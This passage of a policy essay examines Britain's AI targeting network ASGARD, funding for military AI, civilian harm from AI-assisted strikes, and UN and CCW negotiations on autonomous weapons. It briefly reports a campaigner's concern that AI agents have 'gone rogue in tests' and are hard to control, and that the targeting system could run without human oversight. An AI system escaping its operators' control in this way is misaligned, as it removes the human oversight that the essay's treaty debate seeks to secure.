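A drone's camera, a radar or a soldier detects something. Communications software from the American company Anduril carries the data across the network, and software from the German company Helsing identifies the target and records its distinguishing features. The next stage, PRIISM, covers legal review, an estimate of harm to civilians and the choice of a suitable weapon. A person approves the strike, and a weapon such as Helsing's HX-2 attack drone carries it out. General Sir Roly Walker, head of the army, said the process now took seconds or minutes instead of hours or even days.

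The published description doesn't make clear how much of the legal review is done by people and how much by software. This matters more than the reported speed. The approving officer can rely on other people's judgement if lawyers and planners estimate the harm to civilians, but if software produces the estimate, the officer is in something like the Patriot crew's position, with only one machine's output to support another's.

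Drone Wars UK argued in July 2025 that such speed reduces people to "merely rubber-stamping the output of the machine". In a guest article on its site, Matthew Croft, a postgraduate at King's College London, cited an American think tank's claim that Maven, the American targeting system that NATO has bought, allows 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One officer making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, but twenty officers sharing them would have 72 seconds for each, more than the Patriot crew had.

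The rubber-stamp argument is plausible but incomplete. A faster targeting chain doesn't necessarily mean faster approval, because most of the time saved may come from passing data between headquarters more quickly. An army could even use some of that time for checking. Figures on how long officers take over each target and how often they refuse would settle the matter, but Drone Wars UK has none for ASGARD.

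The proposed treaty would not cover ASGARD as long as a person approves each strike, so the system's flaws support a treaty only indirectly. Drone Wars UK quotes The i Paper's report that ASGARD could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule out running it that way if ethical and legal considerations changed. The approval step is therefore a policy that a minister can change, and a treaty would make changing it harder.

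One weapon in the exercise, the DART 250, may be closer to being an autonomous weapon than the network itself. It is a British jet-powered attack drone with a range of 250 kilometres, and its manufacturer says its seeker can home in on jamming equipment. If it can choose a jammer after launch without anyone's approval, it meets the coalition's definition of an autonomous weapon. The two-tier approach would then probably regulate it rather than ban it, because it attacks equipment.

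### Contracts, programmes and money

In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies, including Anduril, Helsing, QinetiQ and Leonardo, that will develop software for ASGARD over four years. The contracts cover the "Decide" part of a cycle the ministry calls "Sense-Decide-Effect". One of the five strands funds computers that process data on the drone or vehicle itself, for use where communications are poor. Drone Wars UK could not establish whether £180 million to £216 million is the total value or the value of each strand.

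Drone Wars UK's list of 26 military AI programmes includes Startle for the Royal Navy, Castle for cyber warfare, and an AI assistant for the pilots of the RAF's planned fighter. Most of what it describes is software that helps people rather than weapons that attack by themselves, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how close Britain is to autonomous weapons.

The Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 greatly increased funding for this work. Singsit (2026) reported in *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment* that the plan's £5 billion for drones also covers autonomous systems. Cole wrote on the Drone Wars UK site in September that the ministry expects to spend £17 billion between 2030 and 2035 on the Digital Targeting Web and the wider digital network it runs on. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the 2025 defence review, told MPs that the web would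 rank targets and allocate them to weapons, and he would have preferred the name "digital kill web".

The plan also gives an initial £300 million to an armed drone, since named StormFighter, that will fly alongside crewed jets. In its 2024 strategy for such aircraft, the RAF expects each supervisor to command a growing number of them. Bode and Watts found the same move from controlling to supervising in air defence, but these aircraft can also be used offensively.

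The Digital Targeting Web is still largely a plan, and funding does not guarantee that it will work. Noah Sylvia's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, calls the concept strong but says it depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus.

### Civilian harm

The United States has used AI targeting systems for longer. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined their early use in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when the technology was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI makes strikes more careful, but it does not prove that the software caused the rise, because commanders may have ordered more strikes or loosened their rules at the same time.

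The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, has become part of the same argument. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a Washington hearing in September at which critics said that people may be unable to verify targets as fast as AI proposes them. Drone Wars UK points to the American use of AI in strikes on Iran as a sign that the technology is advancing faster than legal and political debate. Whether Minab supports that view depends on how the school got onto a target list. An officer using an old map could make the same mistake without AI, though software using old data could repeat it many times before anyone noticed.

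Britain may struggle to learn from its own strikes. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such a record, nobody can say whether ASGARD makes strikes safer or more dangerous, so both the ministry's confidence and the campaign's alarm are hard to test.

Safeguards also have support beyond campaign groups. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, which is mainly about making digital targeting work, recommends balancing speed with legal and ethical safeguards. Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson (2026) make a similar argument in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks.

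### Doubts about AI and drones

In its May 2025 briefing on the defence review, Drone Wars UK doubted that the technology was as good as its promoters claimed. It called AI "far from mature" and said that supposed drone swarms were usually just groups of drones with several operators. In a true swarm, the drones fly autonomously, communicate with each other and follow shared rules with no central controller.

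The distinction is still worth making, since nobody could approve each attack by a true swarm in the way an officer approves a target from ASGARD. The general doubt about AI is less convincing now because models have improved enormously since early 2025, although a good chatbot does not prove that a drone can tell a tank from a tractor through smoke. Cole's own emphasis has also changed. On the Drone Wars UK site in September 2026, he worried about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, because they have "go[ne] rogue in tests" and the ministry plans to use them in war. Progress in AI does not weaken this objection in the same way, because it concerns systems that are capable but hard to control.

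The briefing's scepticism about drones in Ukraine needs a similar correction. Martin (2026) writes in *Drones Have Changed The Face Of Warfare* that drones have "completely dominated the battlefield", and Cole himself now says they have had "a huge impact on warfare". Drone Wars UK can still argue that dominating a battlefield is different from deciding a war, and drones have not decided this one for either side. But the campaign gains little from calling these weapons overrated, because there would be less need for a treaty if they were.

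## The UN talks and votes from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), urged governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments have not yet begun negotiations. In New York, large majorities in the First Committee have backed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since then. In Geneva, the CCW works by consensus, so the states that want a treaty have needed the agreement of a few that don't.

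### The first resolution

The First Committee held its first vote on autonomous weapons in early November 2023, backing an Austrian draft by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, Iran, Israel and North Korea were among those abstaining. Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* does not list Britain as opposing or abstaining, so Britain either voted in favour or did not vote.

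The resolution required very little. Guterres had to ask governments, the ICRC, companies, scientists and campaign groups for their views and write a report for the Assembly to discuss the following year. No state had to negotiate anything or stop developing a weapon. The full Assembly adopted the text in December as Resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. (Some delegations miss one of the two votes, so the totals differ.)

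After the committee vote, Cole called the resolution "an important step forward" because it obliged Guterres to seek views on what to do next. This was a fair description of a modest text. Cole also wanted the British government to pass on the public's concerns, and not only those of people "with a vested interest in developing the technology". The UK Campaign similarly welcomed a "significant step forward" but acknowledged that states had not called for negotiations.

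Even some states that supported the draft wanted the main work to stay with the CCW in Geneva. The United States voted for the draft and Russia voted against it, but both opposed any parallel process that would undermine the CCW. China, South Korea, South Africa, Australia and Pakistan also preferred the CCW. Egypt's delegate objected that the CCW had produced no tangible results, and Argentina's delegate wanted to hear from states that rarely take part in the Geneva talks.

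That same month, the CCW's parties gave their Group of Governmental Experts a new mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring project. The experts would draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from one session to the next.

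### Consultations in New York, a draft in Geneva

In November 2024 the First Committee approved a second Austrian draft, and on 2 December the Assembly adopted it as Resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution set up informal consultations in New York for 2025. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, presented these as a way to advance slow-moving diplomacy. The consultations stopped short of treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch.

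The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* counts 96 participating states and calls this the first international meeting at the UN in New York specifically on autonomous weapons. Britain helped lead a joint statement there that called the CCW the world's "best opportunity" to make progress. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* interprets this as an attempt to stop states discussing the subject outside Geneva. Article 36 advocates a treaty, and the British diplomats may have believed what they said, but the statement did nothing to encourage further talks in New York.

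That September, Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 states that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin them "within the CCW", Britain's preferred forum. Britain did not join the statement. France and Germany did, as did 14 other NATO members according to the list Article 36 published, though its article says 12. Pakistan, which had wanted the subject kept in the CCW in 2023, also joined.

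The text they endorsed already fell short of what Cole and his co-signatories had asked for in 2021. Article 36 pointed out that the text did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and thought this unlikely to change soon, but the group still supported negotiations.

On 6 November 2025 the First Committee voted again, by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots responded by asking states to open negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference a year later "with all those who are willing to do so", which left room to proceed without unwilling states.

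### What British ministers say about a treaty

Ministers have mostly avoided saying whether Britain would support a treaty. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* described the government as opposed to a new treaty at the time. In September 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the General Assembly that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and promised Britain would lead again.

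The following month a peer asked whether this meant supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, replied that Britain was working "constructively and proactively" to fulfil the expert group's mandate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2024). In June 2025 another minister told MPs that Britain was taking part in international dialogue on "lethal autonomy", according to Westminster Brief.

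The Foreign Office faced a more direct question in November 2025, about whether it supported negotiating a treaty in 2027. Stephen Doughty, the minister who answered, did not say whether it did. He called the CCW the right forum because it was "inclusive, expert and consensus based", which he said would give its conclusions the most meaningful impact (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2025).

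This argument has some merit, because a rule that Russia and the United States accept would restrain far more weapons than one they reject. But the CCW helps only if they accept a rule there, and it was barely functioning when Doughty defended it. Its annual meeting that week lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. In a working paper issued afterwards, the United Kingdom (2025) expressed disappointment at this but still called the CCW "the best forum". It also praised the rolling text as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations", whereas the 42 states had called it a basis for negotiations.

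By October 2026 Andy Burnham's government was in office. An MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI, and the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran listed a UN resolution on AI in the military domain, NATO's work and the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. Her answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), did not mention autonomous weapons or a treaty, but the question didn't either, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. It does fit a wider pattern, as researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, have found policymakers paying increasing attention to military AI in general since 2023. Those discussions are broader than the ones about autonomous weapons, and Kumaran described their aim as understanding and "practical risk-reduction measures" rather than binding rules.

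### The experts' report

The Group of Governmental Experts finished its three-year task in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The fullest account of what it agreed is in 日本時事新聞's Japanese report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a weapon combined with technical components that can kill, and that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. They exclude cases where the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target and the moment to strike. Like the coalition's definition, this description leaves out ASGARD.

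Under the report, states should keep these weapons under responsible human command and set suitable limits on the types of target and on an operation's length, scale and area. They should also be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust machines too much. Responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Much of this resembles the "positive obligations" in the letter Cole signed.

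The report is much weaker on prohibitions. It includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, but the ICRC complained that the experts had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and had largely restated general legal principles. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but is not in the final version. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The experts removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. A treaty with the same contents would give Cole many of the regulations he wants but few of the bans, and it would not stop a company from developing autonomous weapons.

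Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text good enough to start negotiations. By then 76 states supported doing so, up from 42 a year earlier. Of these, 70 were among the CCW's 128 parties, up from the 66 reported in an August briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026).

The 76 countries were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, while other counts include any country that supports a binding instrument. Article 36 (2024) wrote that almost 120 countries had expressed support for one, and the coalition's figure was 98 in November 2026, halfway through the Review Conference. A government can want a treaty in principle but dislike the experts' text, or want to negotiate somewhere else.

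On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a draft urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. Russia, Belarus, the United States, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Britain did not, and China abstained, as it had on the first resolution in 2023. That resolution was also opposed by five states: Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger. In 2023 the United States had wanted to protect the CCW from rival talks, but the new draft asked for negotiations inside the CCW, so the choice of forum no longer explains the American position.

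### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding document as an alternative, which states could update easily as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had demonstrated a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama responded on 13 November by proposing to negotiate a protocol within a year. They wanted to settle the remaining disputes during the negotiations instead of discussing them all again first.

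A third proposal, for a protocol by 2028, became the basis for the talks. The table compares these proposals with the decision, using details that 日本時事新聞 took from the conference papers.

| | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
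| Proposal at the conference | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the wording from that point on. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Some of his account of the closed sessions is based on what delegates told one another in the corridors.

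A clear majority supported the 2028 proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". Another sentence now implied that the result would mostly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

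On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Nobody seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Over the following hours, the states that wanted a treaty made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption.

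At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposed wording was that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the wording was that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

The majority gave up more before Russia's last objection than it did in the change of verb, which has attracted most of the attention. Once "protocol" was removed, states would have been negotiating something that might not be a treaty. The majority also lost "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have committed the experts to at least part of the two-tier approach. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired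 the conference, told AFP that he still expects the experts to work out which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate. He confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate" but did not name them, and the official final document does not name them either.

Under that document, the experts must set out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether the law needs further development. They must recommend a legal form for the result, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Their first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027. They report to the parties in 2028 and must adopt the report by consensus, so any state that opposes a protocol can block a recommendation for one.

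The new mandate still goes somewhat further than the 2023 one, because the experts may now write the instrument itself and not just its elements. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling it a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), but Switzerland had chaired the conference and had reason to present it as a success. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The Stop Killer Robots coalition complained of a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding instrument.

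### Where states could negotiate now

The CCW, the first route that Cole and his co-signatories recommended, can still produce a treaty. It has a text, a timetable and a majority of parties in favour, and the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. Japan's government has argued, much as Doughty does, that rules will be effective only if states with advanced technology take part.

States can take part in the talks without accepting the result. Only 111 of the CCW's 128 parties have joined its protocol on blinding lasers. Russia could likewise let others write a protocol on autonomous weapons and stay out of it, but under the consensus rule it can also block any such protocol in the CCW. Unless Russia and the United States change their positions by 2028, the most likely result there is a non-binding document or another postponement.

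A General Assembly conference would also include states outside the CCW. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, but the Assembly adopted the same treaty by vote within days. Britain joined the treaty, but Russia did not. UNA-UK reported that panellists at a Westminster roundtable in 2025 broadly agreed that the CCW was inadequate and saw a new opportunity in the Assembly.

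But the 163 states that voted in favour in October 2026 were asking the CCW to negotiate, which is much easier to support than such a conference for a government that prefers to negotiate in Geneva or does not want to offend the United States. Nobody knows how many of them would vote to move the negotiations, and Britain's efforts in May 2025 suggest that it would resist.

The remaining route is a separate treaty among willing states, like those on landmines and cluster munitions. Verity Coyle proposed this for Amnesty International after the previous Review Conference, in a statement published by its UK section. She now works for Human Rights Watch and called the 2026 outcome "disappointing". Løvold also concludes that states serious about the problem will have to look elsewhere. Because no objector could veto the text, this route offers the best chance of a ban on targeting people, which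 the expert report lacks, but it is also the easiest for the major military powers to ignore.

Britain has no principled objection to treaties made this way. It belongs to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and in its 2025 working paper it called them a "crucial part" of humanitarian disarmament and promised to encourage more states to join. But governments would have to lead a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, and those that have endorsed negotiations so far have not promised to do that. France, Germany and the other states that Brazil spoke for in 2025 offered to negotiate within the CCW. After November 2026, some of them may decide this is no longer realistic, while others may prefer to wait for 2028.
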